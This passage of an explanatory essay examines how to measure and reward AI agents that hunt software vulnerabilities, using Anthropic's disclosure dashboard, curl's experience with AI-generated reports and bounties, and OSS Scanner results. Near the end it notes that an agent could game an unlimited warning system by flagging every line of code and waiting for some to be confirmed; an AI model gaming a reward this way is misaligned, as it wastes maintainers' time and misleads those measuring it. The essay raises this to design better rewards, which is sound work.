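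Anthropic's experience shows how this affects a published count. The company uses its Claude models to search open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard. These are the totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
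| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Three of the totals, including the number of findings reported, were lower than a month earlier. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates, so the company stopped counting them, and that it also removed some findings it had withdrawn. Duplicates had therefore passed through the process and into the published total before anyone noticed.

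Once the maintainers have released a patch, a scorer could group the reported inputs by fix, as DARPA did. But a reward that arrives months later is of little use in training.

Anthropic could report a success rate of 94.2%, 1.7% or several figures in between, depending on which rows it compares. The 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. It includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. The 1.7% is the number of patches divided by the number of candidates, which is unfairly low because people have reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates.

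The rows also don't form a single sequence. The firms reproduce each issue they review, but only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still waiting because of limited capacity.

Anthropic calls the number of patches a slow but more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings. According to figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities (6%) by 22 May. By November the share was 12%.

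In between, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained that almost none of the findings had a patch. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. The company does publish a hash of each finding's details, so when it later reveals a finding, anyone can check that the details have not changed since then. But a hash can't show that the finding is real, so outsiders still have to rely on the company's totals for the many findings it has not revealed.

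The low share of patches fits what Andrew Carney, who managed AIxCC, said in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast about the results. He said that many efforts to automate discovery already existed and that the gap was in writing patches. An agent that earned most of its reward for accepted patches would have less reason to report flaws without fixing them.

Planted flaws also show what a system missed, which real flaws can't do when their total is unknown. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, May 2026) describes a first scan of curl's 178,000 lines with Mythos, one of Anthropic's models. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year from all sources. In May, nobody knew how many there were to find, so nobody could say what share the scan had found. A company could measure this share by planting flaws in a private copy of its software and running the agent on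 that copy as well.

### Inputs the agent has not seen

A company with one agent has no rival teams to supply extra inputs for testing its patches. It could run several agents separately, pool their inputs and test every patch against the pool. But if all the agents use the same model, they may overlook the same inputs. Fuzzing the patched program, as Shellphish did, would add some variety to the inputs.

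Fixes in open-source projects get a similar test after release. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who examine each new fix in curl for omissions and similar mistakes. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly, partly so others can help check the repair before release. Public reports also give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, so curl still handles serious ones privately.

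Neither method replaces human review, but a company training an agent on thousands of repairs a day can't have people read them all. It could have them review a random sample and use the error rate to correct the total.

### Who pays for a wrong report

A team in AIxCC could lose points for a false report, but someone who sends one to an open-source project usually loses nothing, even though volunteers spend hours on it.

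Curl paid bounties for confirmed vulnerabilities. According to The Stack, the programme paid over $100,000 for about 87 of them, or roughly $1,150 each. At that average, a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth $11.50 to its sender. A language model can write a plausible report for much less, so sending such reports made financial sense even though 99 out of 100 would waste the maintainers' time.

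Paying only for confirmed flaws was therefore not enough. In May 2025, Stenberg announced that he would instantly ban anyone who sent what the project considered AI slop. He added in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that he would charge them for the wasted time if he could. At that point, he had seen no valid security reports made with AI help.

The curl project ended its bounty programme on 1 February 2026. Shortly before, it had received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying the main goal was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports.

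The quality of reports to curl soon improved. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem and 15–16% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. Removing the bounty may have helped, but AI tools were improving at the same time, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. It isn't possible to tell from curl alone how much the bounty mattered.

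Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. In May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that he was working more than ever before. Maintainers are finished with a false report once they reject it, but a correct one requires them to repair the flaw, test the fix and announce it.

In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that the project had joined voluntarily. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), gives the maintainers' verdicts:

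| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, and all came with an input or script to reproduce it. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too readily labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

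The final's formula would give this batch very different scores depending on who decides which reports count. If all 41 real problems counted as distinct, proven flaws, the batch would earn 82 points. If only the 5 vulnerabilities counted and the other 40 reports were treated as inaccurate, it would earn 3.8. A crash test alone would produce a score closer to 82, but 3.8 better reflects the maintainers' time.

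A useful reward would need at least three levels, with full credit for vulnerabilities, a little for ordinary bugs and a deduction for false reports. Maintainers would have to classify each report, which takes time, and they might judge severity differently from project to project. This is easier for a company that uses an agent on its own code, because it both pays for the reviews and sets the penalty.

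Curl now asks for proof but does not strictly require it. Stenberg's guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) says that a report should contain a reproducer, ideally a script or program that the security team can run, and asks for a patch as well. Without a reproducer, the team has to write one itself to test the fix. The guide also asks for an opening paragraph written by a human, because machine-written reports tend to be very long.

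Proof of a serious flaw can speed up the response to it. In September, an Anthropic employee used OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's computer. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the problem, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours.

### What a strict demand for proof would miss

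Rewarding agents only for reproducible crashes would miss some of the most dangerous flaws. Anthropic's list of published findings includes a flaw that gave outsiders administrator access to the chat program Rocket.Chat, and another that allowed forged security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library. Both have the highest severity rating, but neither necessarily crashes the program.

This is a reason to accept proof other than a crash. A script that logs in as an administrator without a password is as easy to rerun as a crashing input. But somebody has to define what the program should never allow, and a general-purpose sanitizer can't do that for every application.

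Some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. In the final, Theori's system produced three correct patches without proof, which Team Atlanta took as evidence that language models can understand code without running it. A developer who received only proven findings would have missed those three patches, but would probably also have avoided many of the system's wrong ones.

Requiring proof has become less of a burden since then. Stenberg observes that writing a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a security researcher's work, and "now it's just a prompt or two". If an agent still can't produce one, its warning is more likely to be wrong than it would have been a few years ago, although some real flaws will always be hard to trigger.

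A company could have the agent file such warnings separately from its proven findings, and reward them only if a person or another agent later confirmed the flaw. Published hashes like Anthropic's could establish who noticed the flaw first. The company would need to limit the number of warnings, because otherwise an agent could file one for every line of code and wait for some to be confirmed.
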